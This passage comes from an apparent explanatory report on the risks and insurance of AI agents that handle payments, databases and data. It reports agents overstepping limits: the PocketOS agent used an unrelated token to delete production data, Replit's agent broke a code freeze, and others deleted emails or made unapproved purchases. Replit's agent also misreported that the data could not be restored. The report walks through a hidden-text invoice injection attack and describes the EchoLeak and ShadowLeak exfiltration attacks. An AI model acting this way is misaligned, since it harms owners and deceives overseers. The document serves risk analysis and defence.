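People seem to approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps cut this to 32.5%. With a version that presented the same facts but summed up the consequence in a sentence, the rate was 24.2%. The difference between the last two rates could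 be due to chance, and the researchers describe the whole study as exploratory.

Decisions also took longer with the fuller displays. The median was 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the consequence summary. If the wholesaler's agent asked the finance manager to approve 40 invoices a day, the manager would spend about 22 minutes on them at the slower speed. The manager is more likely to keep spending that long on each one if the policy requires approval only for the few payments above the threshold.

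Some users stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases automatic approval let the action through, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, with some reports counted in both groups. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that the commercial methods then used to reduce approval prompts either let the agent do more unchecked or rely on a correctly configured sandbox. Besides asking whether a person approves large payments, an insurer therefore needs to know how many requests that person sees, what each one shows and how often the person refuses.

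### Isolation, logs and revocation

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which software can reach only the files and network addresses its owner has listed. If the payments agent found a password for a supplier's accounts system in an old email, a sandbox that allowed connections only to the wholesaler's mailbox, accounting package and payment service would stop it from logging in. Narrow scopes on the wholesaler's tokens would not, because they don't limit what the agent can do with someone else's password.

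Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Each time a supplier moves its invoices to a new website, the wholesaler has a reason to loosen the restrictions. A sandbox also doesn't stop the agent from making a wrong payment through the permitted payment service.

If all these controls fail, the owner needs to find out what happened and stop it from continuing. A useful log records the text the model read, the call it proposed, the rule that allowed the call, and anyone who approved it. To stop the agent, the owner revokes its credentials, which prevents further payments but doesn't recover money already sent. Revocation is simple if the agent has its own account and much harder if it shares tokens with staff or other software. Some services check tokens without contacting the system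 that issued them, and they may accept a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting a permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. It acknowledges that this works poorly for recurring work, which is what the payments agent does.

### Allowed actions that are still wrong

A scope or policy limits which actions an agent can take, but it doesn't ensure that an allowed action is right. Suppose a supplier invoices the wholesaler $8,400 for 20 food mixers and delivers only 12. The purchase order matches the invoice, the account is the one on file, and the amount is below every limit, so the agent pays. The wholesaler could add a check against delivery records, which would catch the short delivery but not a full delivery of faulty mixers. Each new check needs another reliable record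 to compare the payment with.

Attackers can stay within the limits too. In the NOMOS banking test, no attack sent money to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for to an existing payee instead, which the policy allowed. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product among several valid choices.

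A series of permitted steps can together do something the owner has forbidden. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains. Hossain and colleagues' system tracks what each file was made from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The system can catch a violation only if the user has stated the restriction and the system has recorded every step.

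Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base their rates partly on a system's safeguards, and a daily limit is one of the easiest safeguards to value. Under the wholesaler's policy, the agent can pay out at most $40,000 a day, whether the cause is a thief, a misread invoice or a missing delivery. If nobody notices the problem for three days, the agent can pay out at most $120,000.

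## What happens when an agent damages its owner's systems or spends money wrongly?

A daily spending limit caps how much a payments agent can lose in a day. Access to a database has no equivalent cap, because one command can delete all the data, and the cost then depends on whether anyone kept a copy.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account about 30 hours later. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its own through Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your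 database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on most of the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
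4. It sent Railway a single delete request. The token was valid and the API asked for no confirmation, so Railway deleted the volume at once.

Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

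Railway also kept offsite copies in case of disaster, and on 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered everything he needed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was recovered "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. PocketOS lost about three days of access and a great deal of staff time, and neither company has put a price on that. An insurer that estimated the claim on the first evening would have included three months of records that were later recovered.

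Crane says every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works rather than what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing the production system's domains would have needed access to production, and could presumably have deleted the volume as well.

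Afterwards, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, although Crane treats it as a confession, because a language model composes such an answer after the event from the text available to it. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands. Crane had paid for what he considered the best model available and written safety rules for the project, but neither stopped the request.

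This case falls between two classes. On a strict reading, the deletion was an out-of-scope action, because PocketOS never gave the agent that token to use. But the agent was trying to finish its owner's task and destroyed its owner's data, so for an insurance claim it looks like accidental damage to the owner's own systems.

### Replit and OpenClaw

The Replit deletion, in July 2025, fits the class of erroneous actions better. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing the company's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY (2025), he wrote that "the rollback did work".

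If an owner had believed the agent, they might have spent weeks rebuilding records that a rollback would have restored much faster. Anyone assessing such a loss should therefore ask the hosting company what can be recovered, rather than the agent that caused it.

The freeze was evidently a request that the agent could ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

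The OpenClaw case shows that an agent can lose an instruction altogether. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers to handle email, calendars and errands. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut down its processes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempted deletion, so the number of emails lost is uncertain.

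Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run approaches the limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the summary left out her instruction to wait. Fortune (2026) reported that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it had worked for weeks. The small inbox never produced enough text to cause the fault, so those weeks were little evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one.

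While updating page numbers for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered them from Dropbox. In October 2026, an agent reportedly erased a finished season of a Swedish television show, *The Challenge*, from a production server. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of work and said the premiere had been postponed. That figure may change, since the first reports about PocketOS also described a permanent loss.

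Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. The count covers only known cases, and calculating a rate would require the number of agents in use.

### What would have stopped the deletions

In each of the three main cases, a narrower permission would have prevented the deletion but left room for another mistake:

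| Case | Permission that would have prevented it | Error it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token that can only change domains | The agent points a customer's web address at the wrong server |
| Replit | A credential for the development database only | The agent writes faulty code, and someone later releases it to production |
| OpenClaw | Read-only access to the mailbox | The agent recommends deleting an important email, and the owner agrees |

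Delayed deletion limits the damage without anyone having to predict the mistake. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. With that delay in place, Crane could have reversed the PocketOS agent's deletion that afternoon.

The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time, and it doesn't cover other kinds of changes. If the wholesaler's agent overwrites one supplier's bank details with another's, the wholesaler may not notice until the unpaid supplier complains a month later. To restore the correct details, the wholesaler needs a history of every change to the record.

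### Wrong accounts, prices and orders

The documented cases of agents misspending money involve much smaller sums. This may be partly because a company can correct a wrong payment in its accounts without making it public, whereas a deleted database can take customers offline and become news.

The best-documented example is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Over a month it lost more than $200, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025), an AI-written entry in an intergovernmental register of AI incidents. Anthropic describes several mistakes. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without researching them. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack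 of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

An insurer would distinguish between these mistakes. The invented account could misdirect customers' payments and leave the shop in a dispute over who should bear the loss. The underpriced cubes were a bad bargain that the shop made itself. The shop missed a profit of up to $85 on the soft drink but paid nothing out.

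The agent's own errors also don't account for all of the $200. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) says that mischievous employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Haggling isn't an attack, but inventing a story to get free stock comes close to one. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports that later trials, which included newsrooms, lost more than $1,000 after users manipulated the agent into giving away inventory. Most of that loss should be classed under manipulated actions.

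The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase. Anthropic had also given Claudius another AI agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which a limit on discounts alone would not have prevented. A shop needs one limit on the total value an agent gives away in any form, though even that would allow a steady run of small, undeserved refunds.

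Ordinary customers can lose money in the same way. In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen through a grocery delivery service for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. Operator was supposed to request confirmation before any purchase. If the delivery service itself had required Fowler's approval, the order would have failed. A $20 spending cap would also have blocked this order, but not an unwanted one for $15.

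### Usage charges

An agent can also run up a bill simply by working. Providers commonly charge for each token a model reads or writes, where a *token* in this sense is a fragment of text, typically part of a word, and has nothing to do with access tokens. At every step of the loop, the model reads the whole text again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, then after *n* steps the model has read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1) tokens.

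A run of 100 steps uses 10.1 million tokens, which costs about $50 at an assumed price of $5 per million. A run of 200 steps uses 40.2 million and costs about $200. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task for twice as many steps therefore costs about four times as much. Compaction and discounts for repeated text reduce this growth, but they don't stop the charges.

Lemkin's bill for his Replit experiment grew quickly, before anything had gone wrong. Three and a half days in, he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. He said he didn't mind, though he estimated that he was on course to spend $8,000 a month.

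A hard spending limit at the provider caps this loss whatever the agent does. The agent can still waste every dollar below the limit, and the limit can cut off useful work halfway through. An email alert is a much weaker control, because an agent that gets stuck on a Friday night can keep spending until Monday. The charges may also be hard to recover, since the provider did supply the computing the agent used.

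### Signed payment mandates

A payment log shows what an agent paid, but it doesn't show what the owner agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the company launched in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, tries to record the agreement as well. It uses *mandates*, which are statements of what a buyer has authorised, signed with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered even one figure. At launch, the protocol had three kinds:

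- **Cart mandate.** The buyer is present. The merchant signs an offer listing exact goods and a price, and the buyer signs to accept it.
- **Intent mandate.** The buyer will be absent. It states in advance what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date.
- **Payment mandate.** This tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part, and whether the buyer was present.

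Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders food mixers and misreads the $8,400 price as $84,000. The merchant has signed an offer for $8,400, so a payment system that checks the mandate will reject the larger amount. Fowler's egg order would also have failed if the grocer had required a mandate, because Fowler had never signed for a purchase.

A valid mandate proves that someone with the buyer's key approved particular terms and that nobody has changed them since. This is better evidence of authority than a valid access token, which shows only permission. The mandate doesn't prove that the buyer read the terms, that the goods were suitable or that the merchant will deliver them. An intent mandate for "20 mixers, up to $10,000" would allow the agent to buy 20 mixers with the wrong plug. Looser advance instructions make the signature weaker evidence that the buyer wanted a particular purchase, and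 owners use agents largely to avoid approving each one.

### How reliable are agents over repeated trials?

Benchmarks usually report how often an agent completes a task on a single attempt, but a business that runs the same task every day needs to know whether the agent will complete it every time. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test from the software company Sierra, measures this with pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in all *k* attempts. A late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 69.2% of the retail tasks on one attempt and 46.2% in all four attempts.

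*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) used a longer task, in which an agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine business over many simulated months. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human tested. Its worst run made no sales and ended with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong, for instance because the agent assumed a delivery had arrived before it had, and the agents rarely recovered.

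Newer models complete far more tasks than those older ones, but consistency seems to have improved more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Given that date, the results don't cover this autumn's strongest models.

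None of these tests is large enough to establish the reliability a payments agent needs. If a seller claims that its agent gets 99.9% of actions right, a buyer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks provide only 400 trials.

### Ten failures in 10,000 actions

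Now suppose the claim is true and the wholesaler's agent pays 40 invoices a day on 250 working days, or 10,000 a year. The expected number of failures is

10,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 10.

If the failures are independent, the chance of a year with none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. About 96% of years would have between 4 and 16 failures. At an average of $800 per invoice, ten entirely wasted payments would cost the wholesaler $8,000 a year, which it could budget for as a running cost.

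Real failures aren't independent, because the same model reads every invoice with the same instructions. If it misunderstands one supplier's layout, it will probably misunderstand that supplier's next invoice too. The τ-bench scores show a similar pattern. The agent completed 46.2% of tasks four times out of four, but it would have completed only about 23% (0.692^4) if every attempt at every task had the same independent 69.2% chance of success. It succeeded consistently at some tasks and failed repeatedly at others. Agents also build on their own mistakes. When a credential failed, the PocketOS agent looked for a more powerful one.

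When failures are linked, the average number per year stays the same, but the number varies much more from year to year. Suppose nothing goes wrong in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, a software update makes the agent overlook records of returned goods, and it pays 100 invoices for stock the wholesaler has sent back. The purchase orders match and the accounts are correct, so every payment passes the policy check. The average is still ten failures a year.

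Suppose a policy covers these errors with a $25,000 retention for each incident. The insurer pays nothing for separate mistakes of $800, because each is below the retention. The faulty update costs $80,000, and if the policy treats it as one incident, the insurer pays $55,000.

The daily limit of $40,000 wouldn't stop those payments either, since 40 invoices at $800 come to $32,000. A rule that suspends the agent after two confirmed wrong payments would help more, but it would still let through the first two and any others the agent made before somebody checked.

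## How do agents misuse data without an attacker?

An agent can disclose data even when nobody has tricked it with injected instructions. The disclosure can be hard to notice because the original data stays in place and everything keeps working, whereas a wrong payment appears in the bank's log and a deleted database can take a website offline. The data's owner may find out only when the wrong recipient writes back.

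Suppose the wholesaler's agent now also answers emails from staff, suppliers and customers. It could misuse data in four ways:

- **It searches more records than its user may see.** A warehouse worker asks why a delivery is late. The agent searches the whole company mailbox and mentions in its answer that the finance director plans to close the warehouse.
- **It sends correct data to the wrong recipient.** The agent prepares an accurate statement of account for supplier 114 and emails it to supplier 141.
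- **It mixes data between customers.** The agent bases a quotation for one hotel on an earlier quotation for a rival, and leaves the rival's discount in the text.
- **It uses data for a purpose nobody allowed.** Suppliers gave the wholesaler their phone numbers so that staff could confirm changes of bank details. The agent uses the numbers to advertise a clearance sale.

Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives a hypothetical example from insurance, in which an agent working for a claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant.

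### From reading to disclosure

An agent with read-only access can't change or delete anything, and this access is fairly safe if the agent's answers go only to someone who is allowed to see everything it reads. If the agent can also send messages, any record it can read may end up in one. For a wholesaler with 300 suppliers, there are 300 × 299 = 89,700 ways to send one supplier's file to another.

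Ordinary permissions don't prevent this misuse. They control whether an agent may use a tool, but not which data it may put into the call or for what purpose, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Besides email, an agent can disclose data in a calendar invitation, a comment on a shared document or a web search query.

### Asana, Meta and Moltbook

On 1 May 2025, the project management software company Asana released an MCP server, a connector that let customers' AI tools query their projects. A bug in the connector could show one organisation's data to users at another. According to a timeline from the security company UpGuard, Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the connector offline and notified customers on 16 June. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the leak lasted a month.

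Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security, another security vendor. The affected data included task details, comments and uploaded files. Asana notified every customer that had someone using the connector, so the estimate probably counts firms whose data others could have seen, rather than firms whose data somebody read.

The Asana incident leaked data between customers because of an ordinary software fault, which Asana described as a bug in its own code. An agent that requested its own company's tasks and received another company's had done nothing wrong.

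The Meta case, from March 2026, is harder to classify. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague asked an agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. An employee then followed its flawed advice, which exposed "huge amounts" of company data to engineers who had no right to see it. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro, but almost two hours according to a report from The Verge, listed in the AI Incident Database as *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

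Mann, who broke the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, reported that the exposed data included user data. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled". Both statements could be true if employees were able to open the data but did nothing improper with it.

The agent posted without authorisation, but a person carried out the step that exposed the data. Read-only access to Meta's systems would not have prevented this, since the agent only had to give bad advice. Zhu similarly notes that a chatbot that cannot change records can still create privacy and professional liability.

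Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had a more conventional fault: its web page's source code contained a database key. Li reports that researchers found the key within days of the forum's launch in January 2026. It exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The founder had said that AI wrote all the code, so a coding tool may have introduced the fault, but no agent chose to disclose the records.

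None of these cases clearly shows an agent choosing to send the wrong data while its access controls were working. Experiments provide better evidence of this, but they first need a definition of "wrong".

### Contextual integrity

Data misuse can be defined as a flow of information that doesn't fit the setting in which someone gave it. This definition comes from *contextual integrity*, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. A list of secret data wouldn't work as a definition, because an agent sometimes has to share confidential data, such as when it sends a supplier's bank details to the bank. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the conditions on which it is shared.

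Suppose a supplier's owner emails that she is in hospital and an order will be a week late. The agent can tell the customer about the delay, but the customer has no need to know why. Telling the wholesaler's buyer, who has worked with her for years, might be fine. In the clearance sale, the phone numbers never leave the wholesaler and its suppliers, but using them is still wrong because suppliers gave them only for security checks.

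*Say Something Else* (2026) points out that a detail that is fine to share with a close friend may be risky to share with a manager, so fixed filters alone can't protect privacy. People also disagree about particular cases. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its test's labels with human judgement. People agreed with 94.3% of the 157 labels that marked an item as private. One disagreement was over a guest's preferences, which hotel staff might use to give better service.

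### Do agents disclose only what a task needs?

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. Each task came with a conversation or document that mixed useful information with irrelevant private facts. In one task, an agent had to approve a code change with a short comment. The agent approved the change but also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

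Agents leaked something in about 10% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. Privacy instructions with worked examples reduced this to between 6% and 18%, while task completion fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. The models are now old, but the pattern of leaks is still useful. An agent has far more room to disclose something when it writes free text than when it fills in fixed fields. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a new forum post, compared with 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

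CI-Work simulates office tasks, usually with four facts the model should pass on and four it should withhold. Models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, which is only partly reassuring because the Meta exposure was internal. DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also passed on only 53% of the necessary facts, so its low leak rate was partly a result of sharing too little.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) presents *AgentCIBench*, a test in which agents work with a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other personal apps. In one case, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a friend "the remaining" items on a to-do list. The agent sent all 12, including four that counted as private in the test. A human assistant could easily have read the request the same way.

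AgentCIScope tests some of this autumn's strongest models. In one task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to update a hiring manager on several candidates. The agent's update included a background-check note about one applicant's criminal record, which the manager was not authorised to see.

The four tests produced these leak rates without extra privacy instructions:

| Test | Tasks | How the researchers chose them | Tasks with a leak, by agent |
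|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDAM (2025) | 246 | People wrote everyday requests and added irrelevant private facts | 10–46% |
| CI-Work (2026) | 125 | People and a language model wrote workplace requests | 16–51% |
| AgentCIBench (2026) | 117 | A search favoured requests that made other models leak | 14–98% |
| AgentCIScope (2026) | 936 | The researchers kept only requests that had already made another agent leak | 33–94% |

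In the last two tests, the researchers selected tasks likely to cause leaks, so the higher rates don't mean that agents have become more prone to them. An insurer could use these results to compare agents, but not to estimate how often a payments agent will leak data in ordinary use.

In AgentCIScope, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked data on 32.5% of tasks in one run and on 46.0% at least once in five runs. If leaks were independent between runs, the five-run figure would have been about 86%, so the agent tended to fail on the same tasks each time, as in τ-bench. A daily task that leaks once may well leak every day, but a firm could find many such tasks before deployment by running its own routine tasks several times on invented data.

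Leak rates also vary by type of data. In AgentCIScope, agents leaked on average 17.1% of credit-card items, 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A filter that looks only for card numbers would target data that agents already protect relatively well.

Goel and Gurevych tested three sets of privacy instructions on three models. One set told the agent to name the recipient and consider what was appropriate for that person before writing. Among the tasks that agents attempted, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to between 16% and 19%, and the agents passed on the necessary information more often. A separate model that redacted each message before it was sent also reduced leaks, but it had no information about what the task required. The share of tasks in which the recipient got all the necessary information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

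Training may help as well. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites one method that substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without harming task performance.

### What access controls miss

Instructions and training leave the model to decide what to disclose. Four controls that software can enforce would each stop some of the wholesaler's mistakes:

| Control | What it could stop | What it would miss |
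|---|---|---|
| Per-user access: the agent can read only what the person asking may read | The warehouse worker learns about the planned closure | A finance employee may read every account, and the agent sends one to the wrong supplier |
| Record-level limits: each task opens only one customer's or supplier's records | One hotel's discount appears in another's quotation | An email in the first hotel's file also discusses the second |
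| Restricted recipients: the agent can write only to approved addresses | A mistyped address sends a statement to a stranger | Supplier 141 is on the approved list and receives supplier 114's statement |
| Short retention: the software deletes the agent's memory and working files after each task | Details from last week's quotation turn up in today's | The agent discloses something during a single task |

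The list of recipients works better if the software ties each address to a record, as the payment policy tied each bank account to a supplier. The agent could then send supplier 114's statement only to supplier 114's contact. This still wouldn't have helped in the hiring manager's case, because the manager was the right recipient for most of the message.

Record-level limits only work if software can separate the records, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) observes that information is often too entangled for strict separation. Telling the agent to ignore the irrelevant parts is weaker because, as *GapLeak* (2026) argues, the agent can still reach the sensitive sources. Per-user and record-level limits can also fail because of ordinary software bugs, as the Asana bug showed.

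Keeping data only briefly can make an incident harder to investigate. After the Asana exposure, the SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025) advised customers to search their access logs and AI-written summaries for other organisations' data. A firm that had deleted both would have had nothing to search. It is better to delete the agent's working files after each task and keep the logs somewhere the agent can't read.

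None of the four controls would stop the agent from advertising the clearance sale. A user with the right access could ask it to contact suppliers, and it would use current phone numbers from the correct records. Dong and colleagues propose software that checks each piece of data in an outgoing call against its permitted purposes and destinations, but somebody would first have to record that the phone numbers are for security checks only.

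### What a data incident costs

At-Bay (2026), a cyber insurer, describes businesses' own use of AI as a source of data exposure and liability. A disclosure can lead to four kinds of cost:

- **Investigation.** Technical specialists and lawyers establish what the agent read, what it sent and who received it. They can cost a great deal even if they find that nobody opened the data.
- **Notification.** Many laws require a firm to tell people about a breach of their personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
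- **Claims.** Customers, employees or suppliers may seek compensation. A supplier's price list usually isn't personal data, so its disclosure may require no notice to a regulator but still break a confidentiality agreement.
- **Regulators.** The firm may have to answer questions, change its systems or pay a fine. In AgentCIScope, agents broke the GDPR's general rules on personal data more often than its stricter rules on sensitive categories such as health. Protecting medical records alone would therefore leave much of this exposure in place.

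Suppose the wholesaler's agent emails a file of 4,000 customers' contact details to the wrong hotel. If the investigation costs $30,000 and notifying each customer costs $3, the wholesaler spends $42,000 before any claim or fine. If the file lists only 40 customers, the notices cost $120, but the investigation may still cost close to $30,000. Under a policy that covers both costs with a $25,000 retention, the insurer would pay $17,000 for the large file and about $5,000 for the small one.

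## How do attackers use an agent's permissions?

An attacker can misuse an AI agent's permissions by stealing its credentials, or by getting the model to propose tool calls the attacker wants. Either way, the request reaches the bank, mailbox or database with a valid token.

### Why a model follows planted instructions

At each step, the model reads one long text, partly written by the owner and possibly partly by strangers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model can't reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on where it came from. Developers can mark where text from each source begins and ends, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some train their models to put the owner's instructions above those of third parties. These measures make a planted instruction less likely to work, but it still can, because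 the markings are only more text and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will put the owner's instructions first.

Willison named *prompt injection* after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the program's own command and the visitor's data to the database separately. This defence isn't available for an ordinary language model, because it receives instructions and data through the same input.

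The supplier-payments agent shows how an attack could work. In this version, the agent can edit supplier records, and the wholesaler's three rules exist only in its instructions:

1. A thief sends an invoice that appears to come from supplier 114. White text on the white page tells any software reading it that the supplier has changed banks and that staff have already confirmed the new account by phone.
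2. The harness extracts the text of the invoice, including the white part, and adds it below the wholesaler's rules.
3. The model reads that a phone call has taken place, which is what the rules require, and proposes a call to change the account on file.
4. The harness sends the call with the agent's own token, and the accounting system updates the record.
5. A week later, supplier 114 sends a genuine invoice for $8,400. The agent pays it into the thief's account, which now matches the one on file.

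The thief needed only the wholesaler's email address. A false statement in the hidden text that somebody had followed a rule was enough, so the text didn't have to tell the agent to break it. An investigator who looks only at the run that made the payment will find nothing suspicious, because the attack happened in a run a week earlier.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" because an agent that combines them can hand its owner's data to a stranger:

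- **Private data.** The agent can read something the attacker wants.
- **Untrusted content.** Text that an attacker controls can reach the model, for instance in an email or on a web page.
- **Outside communication.** The agent can send information somewhere the attacker can see it.

The third capability, sending data out, is easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to load an image from a website, and the address it requests can contain the stolen data. One tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes.

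The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a firm's emails, files and chats. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. An attacker only had to email an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), instructions in the email made Copilot retrieve other internal data and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe.

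Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score means that anyone suffered a loss. Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer, and told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the problem and its customers were unaffected. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the exploit "real-world" in its subtitle, which is accurate only in the sense that the product was in real use. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says that Aim reported the flaw in January and that it was fixed by June.

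A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages, put what it found into a web address and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded the request, because it left from OpenAI's servers. When an agent runs on someone else's computers, a firm that has no evidence of a leak can't assume there wasn't one. OpenAI had fixed this flaw by early August 2025, and it also has no known victims.

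Willison lists more than a dozen such flaws in commercial products since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left, though the models could still follow planted instructions. If a business connects its own mix of tools, no single vendor controls every route by which data can leave.

### The rule of two

The trifecta describes the theft of data, but the thief in the supplier example stole money and didn't need to receive any information. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea to cover this. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

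- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

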